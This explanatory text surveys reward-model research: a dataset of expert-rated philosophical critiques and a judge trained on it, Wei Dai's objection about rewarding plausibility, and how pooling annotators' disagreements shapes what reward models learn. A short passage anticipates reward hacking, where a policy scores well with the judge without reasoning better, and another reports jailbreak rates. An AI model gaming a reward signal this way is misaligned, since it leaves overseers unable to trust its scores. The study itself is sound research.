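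This is the best evidence so far that a reward model can learn what helps readers rather than what pleases them. It depends on a task with a known right answer and thousands of recorded decisions. An explanation may also raise accuracy just by hinting at the verdict. If the policy can detect that a language model wrote a text, an explanation such as "look for the repetitive phrasing" will lead readers to the right decision without making them better at judging the next text.

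A correct decision made with the explanation still on the screen is also a weak test of learning. A tutor trained on the pupil's next answer would get full credit even if the pupil later went back to the old idea, as some of Schneps and Sadler's students did. Scarlatos and colleagues suggest rewarding the tutor for results on a test after the conversation. Those results would be slower and far more expensive to collect than a choice between two explanations.

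## Can a reward model learn to judge arguments that have no agreed answer?

Some questions, such as whether people have free will or whether consequences are all that make an act right, have no answer that anyone can check and no method that everyone accepts for finding one. People can still make progress on them by debating arguments. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) call such questions conceptual in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*. Many questions about how to manage the risks of advanced AI are conceptual, so the team wants AI systems to get better at them.

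A reward model for conceptual questions can learn only from people's opinions of the arguments. Figures for Earth's distance from the Sun can show that a reward model was wrong to prefer the campfire explanation, but no measurement would reveal the mistake if it preferred a popular but bad argument about free will.

### Judging the argument and leaving the conclusion open

Cooper and colleagues think people can judge arguments more reliably than conclusions. Suppose someone defends utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one that does the most good overall, and a critic objects that the theory fails if the universe contains infinite amounts of good. Philosophers who disagree about utilitarianism could still agree that this is a sensible objection, and that it has almost no force if the defender has already limited the theory to finite cases. So the team also thinks arguments are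 easier to judge next to the text they respond to.

The history of philosophy gives some support to the idea that people can judge arguments without agreeing on the answer. Philosophers have settled few of their large debates, but opponents often recognise the same arguments as important, and philosophy textbooks mostly teach arguments.

The approach also assumes that judging arguments well helps people reach better conclusions. The support for this assumption is weaker, and is mainly that people normally use arguments to make up their minds. Someone could correctly assess each argument they hear about utilitarianism and still weigh them badly against one another, or never hear the decisive one.

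### A dataset of rated critiques

The 2025 version of the dataset contains 951 critiques of 442 positions. A position is a text that makes a claim or an argument, and a critique tries to refute it. The team took 168 positions from books and 108 from magazines, blogs and forums, and got most of the rest from students' coursework and language models. The subjects include ethics, politics, AI safety and decision theory, the study of how to choose rationally. Language models wrote about half the critiques. The team picked some of these because the best LLM judges disagreed about them, so the dataset contains many cases that are hard for LLMs to judge.

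One position is a proposed counterexample to the rule, usually traced to David Hume, that no conclusion about what ought to be follows from facts alone. It uses characters from P. G. Wodehouse. The argument is that Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline, and all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true, so Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline. Both premises look like facts, but the conclusion is a moral claim.

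The critique that the first premise already contains an "ought" is weak, because that premise only describes what Aunt Dahlia believes, and someone who thinks Bertie should stay single could accept it. A strong critique is that the "ought" is in the second premise, since anyone who says all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true has accepted her moral beliefs too.

Raters score each critique from 0 to 1 on seven dimensions. The table shows the scores from Emery Cooper, the main rater, and from Claude Opus 4, a 2025 Anthropic model that overrated the weak critique.

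| Dimension | What it measures | Strong critique (Cooper) | Weak critique (Cooper) | Weak critique (Opus 4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centrality | How much the position depends on the claims under attack | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Strength | How far the critique refutes those claims | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.9 |
| Correctness | How much of the critique is true | 1.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 |
| Clarity | Whether a careful reader can pin down its meaning | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
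| Dead weight | How much of it contributes nothing | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Single issue | Whether it sticks to one point | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Overall | How good it is, all things considered | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.9 |

Centrality times strength estimates how much the critique should lower the confidence of a reader who had found the position convincing, so a product of 0.25 means a reduction of a quarter. The team relies on the product because raters often can't tell a strong objection to a minor point from a weak objection to a major one. The overall score starts from this product, then moves up or down for insight, clarity and errors. Under the rubric, a critique gets no credit for strength by pointing out that most philosophers reject a view, and little for disagreeing without giving a reason.

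### The weighted pairwise ranking error

To test a model, Cooper and colleagues ask it for overall scores and check whether it puts critiques of the same position in the same order as the expert. For each pair that the expert scored differently:

- The error is 0 if the model's order matches the expert's.
- The error is the gap between the expert's two scores if the model's order is the reverse.
- The error is half that gap if the model scores both critiques the same.

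They average the errors over the pairs for each position, then over all positions. The result is the weighted pairwise ranking error.

In the Aunt Dahlia example, Cooper's scores are 1.0 and 0.0, so the gap is 1.0. Opus 4 scored the weak critique at 0.9. If it scored the strong one at 0.95, the error would be 0, even though its score for the weak critique was far too high. If it scored the strong one at 0.85, the error would be 1.0, and if it scored both at 0.9, the error would be 0.5. For two critiques that the expert scored at 0.45 and 0.43, the error could not exceed 0.02. A small maximum is sensible here because the expert might reverse such a close pair on another day.

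The distance between the model's scores and the expert's depends partly on how harshly the model grades overall, which is less interesting. Most critiques in the dataset are bad, with an average overall score of just over 0.3. By squared error, only a few leading models of 2025 did better than giving every critique the average score.

The table shows some results from 2025 on 856 pairs. Guessing gets half the weighted comparisons wrong, so we can roughly convert each error into a percentage.

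| Judge | Ranking error | Share wrong, weighted by gap |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.080 | about 23% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.090 | about 26% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 0.099 | about 29% |
| GPT-4o | 0.146 | about 42% |
| Guessing | 0.173 | 50% |

Newer and larger models generally did better. Extra "thinking", in which a model reasons at length before it answers, made little difference. It lowered Opus 4.1's error from 0.090 to 0.086 and raised Claude Sonnet 4's from 0.098 to 0.112. Cooper and colleagues guess that companies train this kind of reasoning mostly on mathematics and programming, and that it doesn't carry over to philosophy.

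The dataset has since grown to 1,461 arguments against 560 positions. According to the research group Epoch AI, the headline measure is now the correlation between a model's overall scores and the experts' average, multiplied by 100. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index*, estimate that a perfect judge would get about 85, because the human ratings are noisy. In August 2026 the best models were still well below that, but if past trends continued, they would start to approach it in about a year. On a separate test of 407 decision theory questions that do have right answers, Claude Fable 5 got 98 percent right.

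### How far the experts agree

Cooper rated 946 of the 951 critiques, so a model that does well on this dataset has mostly learned to agree with one person. She and the other raters spent 5 to 15 minutes on each short critique, and *Conceptual reasoning dataset v0.1 available* (2025) mentions some critiques that took more than half an hour. Most preference datasets are rated with far less care. But careful ratings could still be idiosyncratic, so five other people rated some of the same critiques.

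To compare two raters, the team adds up the differences between their scores, with these weights:

difference = 0.5 × overall + 0.2 × (centrality × strength) + 0.1 × clarity + 0.1 × correctness + 0.05 × dead weight + 0.05 × single issue

(If Cooper scored a critique's clarity below 0.5, only the clarity and overall scores count, with equal weight.) For the weak critique of Aunt Dahlia, the difference between Opus 4's scores and Cooper's is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 1.0 = 0.73.

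On the 209 critiques that both Cooper and Caspar Oesterheld rated, their ratings differed by an average of 0.139, while GPT-5's differed from Cooper's by 0.208. Two other raters differed from Cooper by 0.151 and 0.159 on the critiques they shared with him, and GPT-5 differed from him by about 0.21 on those critiques. The other experts were clearly closer to Cooper than GPT-5, the best model of 2025, was, but not by a huge margin.

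When raters differ widely, they discuss the critique. A rater who has overlooked something can add a new rating, and the old one stays in the dataset. The team tested this procedure on 52 critiques. Four people rated all of them and two others rated some, without seeing one another's scores. The raters then met for seven or eight hours to discuss their disagreements. Their first ratings differed from the final average by between 0.081 and 0.127, and their final ratings by between 0.058 and 0.069. GPT-5's ratings differed from that average by 0.169.

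People who argue for eight hours may converge because they are tired or polite. Each rater's own scores also count toward the average, which makes the agreement look a little better than it is. Cooper and colleagues told raters to change a score only because of a point about the argument, not just because others disagreed. Some evidence also suggests that conformity wasn't the main cause. Cooper rechecked most of her own scores before seeing anyone else's, and this alone reduced the distance between her scores and the eventual average from 0.123 to 0.077. Many of her first errors were apparently slips she could find by herself.

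The discussions also provided a small test of the idea behind the dataset. In one case, raters who held opposite views about a critique's conclusion came to agree closely about its strength. Most large disagreements shrank to 0.3 or less. They most often came from different readings of the texts and different standards for how much detail a refutation needs.

Three disagreements stayed large. In one, the position was that the state should require every district to match the country's ethnic mix, by relocating households if necessary. The critique was that people have a right to choose where they live. Four raters gave the critique overall scores of 0.13, 0.40, 0.45 and 0.70, partly because they disagreed about whether anyone who proposed such a policy would already have considered this right and decided to override it.

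In another unresolved case, the position was that only interference by other people can make someone unfree. The critique was that a person born without legs is just as unfree to walk as one whose government removed their legs at birth. How strong this seems depends on whether the reader shares the intuition, and people's intuitions often agree with their conclusions. So a rater's own philosophical views can still affect the scores. Cooper and colleagues found this a much smaller problem than differences of interpretation, but they acknowledge that other raters might have produced different results.

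### Training a judge on the ratings

In *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* (2026), researchers on the same project trained a model to predict the ratings, as a step toward a reward model for conceptual questions. They started with Qwen 3.6-27B, an open-weight Chinese model, and asked it to score each critique with one digit from 0 to 9. The final score is the average of the digits, weighted by the probability the model gives each one. If it gives 7 a probability of 0.6 and 8 a probability of 0.4, the score is 7.4. The model writes no reasoning. The experts had left few comments with their ratings, so there was little human reasoning to imitate.

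Training adjusts the ten probabilities toward a bell curve centred on the expert's rating:

target(k) ∝ exp(−(k − m)² / 2s²)

loss = −Σ target(k) × log p(k)

Here k is a digit, m is the expert's rating on the digit scale, s is the width of the curve and p(k) is the model's probability for the digit. If the rating is 5 and the width is one digit, the target puts about 40 percent on 5, 24 percent each on 4 and 6, and 5 percent each on 3 and 7. A model that answers 6 therefore has a much smaller loss than one that answers 9, which is reasonable because the expert's rating is uncertain. Training on the average alone would allow strange solutions, such as putting half the probability on 0 and half on 9 for a rating of 4.5.

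Each training example is a single critique with a rating, so the training is regression, as it is with NVIDIA's helpfulness ratings. The test compares critiques of the same position and measures the ranking error. Training on ratings makes better use of this dataset because 163 of the 442 positions in the 2025 version had only one rated critique, and a method that learns from comparisons within a position could have learned nothing from them.

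The researchers split the data into training and test sets in five ways. After three passes through the training set, the model's error on new critiques had fallen in all five. On average, this closed about half the gap to Claude Opus 4.8, a stronger model that wrote out its reasoning. For one split, they also trained the model for twelve passes on fewer critiques, because they set some aside to monitor the training.

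| Training | Critiques used | Error in English | Error in Mandarin |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.111 | 0.098 |
| Three passes | 343 | 0.076 | 0.084 |
| Twelve passes | 262 | 0.053 | 0.055 |

Twelve passes over the training data cut the error by more than half. The model came close to memorizing the training ratings and still improved on new critiques, although developers usually avoid repeated passes when they train on comparisons. The researchers tried this on only one split of the data, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

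The researchers conclude that models can already judge arguments better than they do when simply asked, and that training brings out this ability. The success of linear probes fits this conclusion.

### Did the judge learn about arguments or about style?

Most of the improvement was in scoring bad critiques. One of the test sets contained 100 critiques that the expert had scored at 0.1 or lower. Before training, Qwen scored 29 percent of the 58 written by language models and 10 percent of the 42 written by people at 0.9 or higher. After training, it scored none of the 100 that high.

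This could mean that the judge had learned to recognise empty arguments, or that it had learned to recognise a language model's prose and mark it down. Cooper and colleagues warned in 2025 that the dataset makes the latter easy, because the critiques by language models are disproportionately weak and the long ones that the team wrote are almost always strong. They suspected that a model could do well in "meaningless ways" by using such differences. The researchers who trained the judge offer another explanation for the high scores before training. The project had used LLM judges to help select critiques, so some of the bad ones were included because a judge had overrated them.

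To test whether the judge relied on style, the researchers had it score reworded versions of the critiques. The trained judge still outperformed the untrained one, so it hadn't simply memorized the wording of its training examples. The researchers acknowledge that this result doesn't prove the judge follows the reasoning, because a superficial cue could remain after rewording.

Another reason for caution is that the untrained model, which gave top marks to many bad critiques, also gave nearly the same scores when the critiques were reworded. Whatever earned those bad critiques high scores must therefore have survived the rewording. It may have been the general form of a language model's critique, such as a confident opening followed by a familiar-sounding objection, and training could have taught the model to penalize that form.

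Translation into Mandarin changes the surface more. After three passes, the trained model did worse than the untrained one on the Mandarin critiques in two of the five splits. The researchers suggest they stopped training too early, and point to the low Mandarin error after twelve passes. But they ran the longer training on a split where Mandarin had already improved after three passes, so this doesn't show that more training would fix the two splits that got worse.

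A stricter test would compare only critiques written by language models, so that recognising the writer would not help. Researchers could also make counterfactual pairs, like those that expose other shortcuts, by changing only the step on which a critique depends. In the Aunt Dahlia example, they would move the hidden "ought" from one premise to the other.

### Convincing arguments and good ones

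Researchers collected comparisons between arguments long before anyone used such comparisons to train a chatbot. In 2016, Habernal and Gurevych published an early dataset in which people picked the more convincing of two arguments from online debates. IBM's Project Debater later produced larger datasets, though their arguments were only a sentence or two long.

Some teaching software collects similar choices from students. A student answers a multiple-choice question and explains the answer, then reads other students' explanations, picks the most convincing one and may change their answer. Researchers have turned these votes into Bradley–Terry scores and trained models to predict the scores from the text. How well this works depends heavily on the subject and the type of question. An explanation for a wrong answer can also win many votes. A teacher can catch this with the answer key, but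 philosophical questions don't have one.

Current language models agree only moderately with people's choices between arguments. Ocampo, Nyiranziza and Ceolin (2026), in *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models*, gave 12 open models 13,952 pairs of arguments on 20 debate topics. The models picked the argument that was more logical, more persuasive, or more helpful in resolving the disagreement. The best model, a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama, scored 0.49 for agreement with people, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Ocampo and colleagues also used the Bradley–Terry model to rank the arguments, and the language models' rankings again matched the human ones only moderately.

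It is hard to say whether the models or the people were at fault. Only one crowdworker judged each pair, so nobody knows how often a second worker would have agreed with the first. The models were at least consistent, giving different verdicts across three runs in fewer than 8 percent of cases.

These datasets also have a different aim from the one Cooper and colleagues built. If the aim is to predict what people find convincing, people's choices are right by definition. Cooper's ratings are meant to measure how much an argument should move a reader, and she could get that wrong. Training a reward model doesn't distinguish between these aims, because in both cases the model learns to match human judgements, so any difference has to come from the care that went into the ratings.

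### Wei Dai's objection

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has written about AI and philosophy for many years, doubts that care is enough. Dai argues that training AI systems to give answers that sound plausible to people will make it harder to tell whether the systems are good at philosophy. People judge philosophical work mainly by whether it seems plausible, and a system trained to pass that test will pass it whether or not its reasoning is sound.

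Dai adds that people with different starting points can find incompatible philosophies highly plausible. Analytic philosophers, continental philosophers and thinkers in non-Western traditions have each developed views that their adherents find compelling, so training on any one group's judgement might reproduce that group's starting point. Dai would prefer to train a system in some other way, have an independent reason to expect it to be competent, and use plausibility only to detect errors. Ideally, people would first work out what good philosophical reasoning is, though Dai describes that problem as far from solved.

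One reply is that there is no real alternative. On this view, training a system to imitate human philosophers or to give consistent answers would still select for plausibility in some form. A developer could instead train it to act in simulated worlds where philosophy is useful, but nobody knows what those worlds would look like. People also develop their own ideas by asking whether those ideas seem right. A second reply is that philosophy isn't special, since an economic policy can also look good and be bad, so researchers should work on the general problem of rewarding what is good over what looks good. But a bad economic policy eventually causes damage that people can see, whereas a bad theory of ethics might never be exposed that way.

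Cooper and colleagues' method partly answers Dai's objection, though they weren't writing in response to it. Their raters spend many minutes on a critique, look for its exact target and have to defend their scores to people who disagree. A critique that only sounds plausible is much less likely to get past them than past a rater in a hurry. Cooper and colleagues included the clarity score partly to deal with arguments so tangled that nobody can find the flaw. None of this helps if all the raters share a blind spot, and discussion among them would probably make a shared mistake look more certain.

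Dai raised this problem of shared bias in the comments on *How do we more safely defer to AIs* (2026), an essay about when people could hand safety research over to AI systems. The essay suggests that judgement at the level of top human experts would probably be enough, perhaps with several ways of reasoning combined. Dai asked whether such a combination would still inherit the biases that experts share. The essay's author replied that the estimate already allowed for this, and still thought expert-level judgement would probably be enough.

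The objection applies more strongly to some uses of the ratings than to others. Using the dataset as a benchmark is roughly what Dai recommends, because it checks systems that developers trained in other ways. A reward model trained on the same ratings would instead make them a training target. The researchers who trained the judge want to take this step next, by training language models to write arguments that the judge scores highly. They expect reward hacking, in which the model being trained finds ways to score well without getting better, to be a major challenge. At that point a high score from the judge would no longer be good evidence of sound reasoning, and people would have to read the arguments themselves or use ratings that had played no part in the training.

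Checks that don't depend on anyone's taste in arguments would help. Cooper and colleagues have built one that asks separate copies of a model for related probabilities. If a model assigns a claim a probability of 30 percent, it shouldn't assign 40 percent to that claim and another both being true. The team has checked 567 of these constraints by hand. A model that violates any of them has made a mistake, whatever the right answer is, but a model could satisfy all of them and still be wrong about free will.

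## Does the learned judgement fit people who were not asked?

One person supplied nearly all the ratings behind the judge of philosophical arguments, so at best it has learned her standard. Reward models for chatbots learn from dozens or thousands of people, who are still a tiny fraction of those who will read the answers. How well a reward model suits everyone else depends on how much people agree and on how training handles their choices when they disagree.

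### Testing on annotators left out of the training

OpenAI ran the most direct test while building InstructGPT. Ouyang and colleagues divided their annotators into five groups, trained a reward model on the choices of four groups, and had it predict the choices of the fifth. They did this five times, leaving out a different group each time. The reward models picked the same answer as the held-out annotators in 69.6 percent of comparisons, compared with 72.4 percent for the annotators they had learned from. Guessing would get 50 percent, so the models kept about seven-eighths of their advantage over guessing when predicting the choices of new people.

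The team also hired separate annotators who supplied no training data. These people preferred InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's about as often as the original annotators did.

So the reward models had learned more than the quirks of particular annotators. But all five groups belonged to one team. OpenAI chose its members with a screening test, partly for their sensitivity to the preferences of different demographic groups, gave them the same written instructions, and answered their questions in a shared chat room. More than 96 percent of the data was in English. The separate annotators did not take the screening test but came through the same recruitment firms. The result shows that a standard learned from some members of a recruited and instructed team carries over to other members, but not whether it carries over to people OpenAI would not have hired.

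*PEBS* (Raj, 2026) reports a similar test on a more varied group, the participants in PRISM, who came from 75 countries. A reward model trained on the choices of 1,113 annotators correctly predicted 64.0 percent of the choices of 278 others. That is lower than OpenAI's figure, but the variety of the people may not be the reason, because the prompts, the answers and the underlying network also differed.

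### How far agreement limits accuracy

If eight people in ten prefer the tilt explanation of the seasons and two prefer the campfire one, the best possible reward model always predicts "tilt" and matches a person's choice 80 percent of the time. Two people drawn at random from this population agree 68 percent of the time, because they both choose tilt 64 percent of the time and both choose the campfire 4 percent of the time.

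OpenAI's annotators agreed with one another 72.6 percent of the time. As with HH-RLHF, the limit this puts on accuracy depends on how hard the individual pairs were. If all of them were equally hard, the majority's share p must satisfy

p² + (1 − p)² = 0.726

which gives p = 0.84, so a perfect reward model would reach 84 percent. If the disagreement all came from toss-ups, the limit would be the agreement rate itself. The actual reward models, at 72.4 percent, were therefore somewhere between nearly perfect and 11 points short, and the agreement rate can't settle which. (The separate annotators agreed with one another more, 77.3 percent of the time, although nobody had screened them.)

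Agreement within a team also doesn't show that people outside it share its preferences. If eight people in ten in a second population preferred the campfire explanation, two of its members would also agree 68 percent of the time. But a reward model that had learned from the first population would correctly predict only 20 percent of the second population's choices.

### What pooling does to a disagreement

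Suppose 60 percent of annotators choose explanation A over explanation B. The Bradley–Terry model then scores A higher than B by log(0.6/0.4), or 0.41. The gap would be the same if every annotator were torn between the two and chose A 60 percent of the time. In the first case, a chatbot that always gives A disappoints the same 40 percent of its readers every time, whereas in the second, nobody minds much either way. The reward model can't distinguish the cases because its training data doesn't show who made each choice.

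With three explanations, pooling can also change which one comes first. Let A be the short tilt explanation, B a longer version of it with a friendly comparison, and C the campfire explanation. Sixty percent of annotators rank them A, B, C. The other 40 percent enjoy a longer read and rank them B, C, A. If annotators compare every pair equally often, the win rates are:

| Explanation | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average |
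|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (short, tilt) | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B (longer, tilt) | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C (campfire) | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

A majority prefers A to each of its rivals, but B gets the highest score. The best-fitting Bradley–Terry scores put B about 0.3 above A, and C about 1.2 below A. The model therefore predicts that 42 percent of people choose A over B, although 60 percent do. This happens because the fitted scores have to reproduce each explanation's total number of wins, and B gains enough wins from everyone preferring it to C that its score rises above A's.

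Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that this holds in general. With unlimited data and every pair equally likely to come up, Bradley–Terry training ranks answers by their average win rate against all the others, a rule voting theorists call the Borda count. It isn't obviously a bad rule, since nobody puts B last, 40 percent of annotators put A last, and many people would accept B as a fair compromise. But no developer chose the rule for that reason, because it comes with the Bradley–Terry formula.

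It also makes the ranking of two good explanations depend on what else is in the dataset. Without the campfire explanation, annotators would compare only A and B, and A would win.

The Borda count is also well known for letting people gain by misreporting their preferences. The 60 percent who like A best could claim to prefer C, the campfire explanation, to B. The average win rates would then be 60 percent for A, 50 for C and 40 for B, and A would come first. To get this result, these annotators would have to vote for a false explanation over a true one. Paid contractors have little reason to do this, but users who know that their votes train a chatbot might.

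Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term hidden context for anything that affects a choice but isn't part of the reward model's input, such as the annotator's identity. In their example, a chatbot advises American students on applying to college and learns from its users' feedback. Most of the users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students. If the information is worth 10 points to each of the 20 percent who need it, and the annoyance is worth −1 point to each of the others, including it has an average benefit of 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2 points. But answers that include it lose 80 percent of their comparisons with answers that don't, so the reward model learns to favor answers that leave it out.

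A model trained to predict ratings would learn the average benefit instead, if people could rate their own benefit on a common scale. Comparisons don't show how much someone cares. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method using comparisons alone can always rank answers by average benefit, however much data it has. The ranking learned from comparisons does match the ranking by average benefit when opinions vary in the same way around every answer, which may be roughly true of many everyday prompts. Following the average is also risky, because it gives the most weight to the people with the most extreme preferences.

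### Preferences that the answers leave no room for

PRISM's answers differ mainly in style, which gave its annotators little chance to express preferences about substance. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026) compared the variety in chatbots' answers with the variety in people's preferences. They surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday prompts in a local language and chose among four answers to each. The researchers picked three of the four to represent two opposing values and a balance between them. The values came from two scales that summarize much of the variation in a worldwide survey: secular versus traditional, and self-expression versus survival (roughly, personal autonomy versus economic and physical security).

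In all five countries, people's choices clustered around the balanced position but spread widely in every direction. Then 21 language models answered the same prompts. In English, nearly all their answers leaned towards secular and self-expressive values, where only 41 percent of the people's scores fell.

Developers usually get candidate answers by sampling from a model several times independently. On average, only 15 percent of sets of four answers sampled this way contained an answer with traditional values, and 30 percent contained one with survival values. Someone who wants religious comfort after a death in the family might be shown four secular answers and choose the one with the kindest wording, so the dataset would record a preference about wording. When Zhang and colleagues instead asked a model to write four answers together that "represent diverse values", the shares rose to 60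 and 53 percent.

How the answers were produced had a large effect on training. The team had a GPT-4o judge choose answers according to one of the four values, then trained Llama models on its choices. With independently sampled answers, even ones from 21 different models, the trained models beat the originals on the judge's value barely more often than chance. With answers written to differ, they won about 70 to 90 percent of the time. The judge is much more consistent than a person, and it also graded the results, so these figures don't measure how well a model would learn from real people. The team also trained the models directly on the judge's choices, so the results don't test a separate reward model.

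The team used the second method to collect Community Alignment, which contains 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the five countries. Two-thirds of the comparisons are not in English.

### Whose opinions older reward models matched

Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, compared reward models with the public directly. The seven open models in the study were already old, dating from around 2023. Elle gave them questions from American opinion surveys, had them score each possible reply, and converted the scores into shares:

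share of reply c = e^(score of c) / sum of e^(score) over all the replies

Elle then compared these shares with the actual replies of 60 demographic groups, and ran a similar comparison on PRISM. On PRISM, alignment with all respondents together ranged from 0.732 to 0.930 across reward models, where 1 is a perfect match. Alignment varied more between reward models than between groups.

The models ranked the groups they matched best in broadly similar orders, with an average correlation of 0.67 on the survey questions. They most closely matched people from the American South and people with less formal education, and matched some religious groups and people with more extreme political views less well. Elle also added descriptions of a group to the prompt and found no evidence that this steered the models away from their biases.

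A reward model can have a high alignment figure without representing anyone. One that gave every reply the same score would produce an even spread of opinion, which might be close to that of a divided public. Survey replies are also very different from the chatbot answers these models learned to score. That may be why the groups they matched best don't seem to hold many of the secular, self-expressive values that the 21 language models favoured. The consistent order of the groups is harder to dismiss, though newer reward models may produce a different order.

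### Who rates, and what happens to their disagreements

Training on ratings from different groups changes what a model learns. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rate a language model's answers to prompts about gender. The model had no safety training, and each person rated five answers for toxicity, emotional awareness and three other qualities.

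In a regression controlling for participants' other characteristics, men rated the answers 18 percent less toxic than women did. Conservatives rated them 27 percent more emotionally aware than liberals did, and Black participants rated them 44 percent more emotionally aware than White participants did. The researchers then trained seven language models on each group's ratings, using direct preference optimization, and had GPT-4o mini score the results. Models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower on toxicity than those trained on men's. For emotional awareness, models trained on liberals' ratings scored 0.049 higher than those trained on conservatives', and models trained on White participants' ratings scored 0.046 higher than those trained on Black participants'.

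In each contrast, the group that had rated the original answers more harshly produced the model with the better score. The groups may hold different values, or some may be stricter markers. Group membership is also a poor guide to an individual's judgement, since agreement on toxicity within the groups was only 0.33 to 0.44 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement.

The way the researchers handled conflicting ratings made a much bigger difference:

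| Ratings used in training | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Every rating | −0.242 |
| The average for each answer | −0.229 |
| The majority's rating | −0.158 |
| The first rater's rating | −0.146 |
| Only ratings on which everyone agreed | −0.039 |

Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement among raters contains useful information and that discarding it weakens training. The amount of data probably explains part of the pattern, since keeping every rating provides more of it and requiring full agreement leaves very little. But it can't easily explain why averaged ratings did nearly as well as the full set. An average still reflects a lone rater's strong objection, which a majority vote discards.

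These results are based on GPT-4o mini's ratings of how toxic the trained policies were. Nobody asked the participants whether a policy trained on their own group's ratings suited them better.

### Adjusting for each annotator's scale

If some annotators are just stricter than others, a developer can correct for it. Raj's method leaves the reward model as it is and adds a conversion for each annotator:

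rating = slope × score + offset

The offset captures how generous the annotator is, and the slope captures how strongly their ratings respond to a change in the score. Both are hard to estimate from a few ratings, so the method pulls each estimate towards the average for all annotators. The weight on the annotator's own estimate is

ω = τ² / (τ² + V)

where τ² is how much annotators really differ and V is the uncertainty of this annotator's estimate. Suppose offsets vary among people with a standard deviation of 10 points, and single ratings vary around a person's usual level by 20. After five ratings, V is 400/5 = 80 and ω is 100/180, or 0.56. If the five ratings average 18 points above what the reward model led us to expect, the method adds 10 points. After 20 ratings with the same average, it would add 15.

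On PRISM, where 1,394 people had rated answers from 0 to 100, Raj's method reduced the typical error in predicting a new rating from 25.5 points to 23.3 (8.6 percent). Most of the gain came from the offsets. Estimates made without the other annotators' ratings reduced the error to 23.7, but they needed about 20 ratings per person before they helped, compared with five for Raj's method. With about three ratings per person, even Raj's method did worse than treating everyone alike. It also made predictions worse for 28.1 percent of the annotators. It pulls estimates hardest towards the average for people with few ratings and unusual standards.

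The correction changed none of the predicted choices. Pairwise accuracy was 68.34 percent before and after, because shifting or stretching a scale keeps the answers in the same order. For the same reason, the method can't represent a disagreement between two people about which explanation of the seasons is better. The correction can still matter when a policy trains on the sizes of scores or when a developer combines ratings from different people.

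Raj also checked whether a developer could use demographics instead of the individual ratings. Of six characteristics, including age, region, education and politics, only gender had a detectable effect, and it explained less than 2 percent of the variation in offsets.

### Scores that show how much people disagree

A reward model can also give an answer a range of scores. Siththaranjan and colleagues tried two forms of this. One gives each answer a bell curve with its own centre and width, which is close to what Thurstone proposed in 1927. The other gives a probability to each of several fixed scores, like a histogram. In both, the chance that answer A beats answer B is the chance that a score drawn from A's range exceeds one drawn from B's.

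Researchers tested the idea on HH-RLHF, a dataset in which some annotators chose the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one. A reward model trained on both parts has no information about which instruction an annotator was following. For the test, the researchers used jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer.

| Training data and method | Prefers the harmful answer | Picks the more helpful answer |
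|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness choices, single scores | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness choices, single scores | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both, single scores | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Both, histogram, ordinary use | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Both, histogram, lowest 1 percent of the range | 13.4% | 66.2% |

In the last row, the researchers judged each answer by the score at the bottom of its range. Harmful but helpful answers have a wide range because one set of annotators liked them and the other didn't, so this rule lowers their scores. Compared with the ordinary reward model, it roughly halved the jailbreak rate and lowered accuracy on harmless prompts by two points.

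The ranges also showed that the data mixed two standards, although the model had received no indication that there were two instructions. In the bell-curve version, the text of the answers accounted for 89 percent of the variation in scores when the model trained on helpfulness alone, 77 percent for harmlessness alone, and only 53 percent for the mixture.

Judging an answer by the bottom of its range of scores makes sense when the objection is that the answer helps someone build a weapon. But when people disagree about politics or religion, the same rule gives a small minority nearly a veto, and a policy trained this way might learn to avoid saying anything that anyone could dislike.

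The width of a bell curve is harder to learn than it looks. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, point out that doubling every centre and every width leaves all the predicted choices the same. Comparisons therefore can't fix the scale on which disagreement is measured. Their remedy adds two questions about each answer on its own: does it reach a low standard, and does it reach a high one? If the two standards lie at τ₁ and τ₂ on the scale, and z₁ and z₂ are the shares of "yes", converted into standard deviations, then

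width = (τ₂ − τ₁) / (z₁ − z₂)

centre = τ₁ + width × z₁

In this example, the standard for "acceptable" is −1 and the standard for "good" is 1. If 84 percent of people think an explanation is at least acceptable and 50 percent think it is good, then z₁ is 1 and z₂ is 0, so the width is 2 and the centre is 1. If 98 percent think it is at least acceptable and 50 percent think it is good, the centre is still 1 but the width is about 1, because people agree more.

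Fang and colleagues report that their method improved both reward models and the policies trained with them on four datasets with conflicting choices. But those datasets contained no answers to the two extra questions, so the team derived them from the scores of existing reward models or LLM judges. The amount of disagreement in such a model therefore depends partly on another model's quality scores.

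A bell curve also has only one peak. If half of all readers love the campfire explanation and half find it patronising, the curve will centre on a lukewarm opinion that hardly anyone holds. *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) avoids this with the technique behind many image generators. A small network starts from a random number and turns it into a score in several steps, guided by a language model's hidden state for the answer. Repeating this from different random numbers produces a collection of scores, which can have any number of peaks. In tests against repeated human ratings, the collections showed more separate peaks when people disagreed more. The reward models were also at least as accurate as conventional ones trained on the same data.

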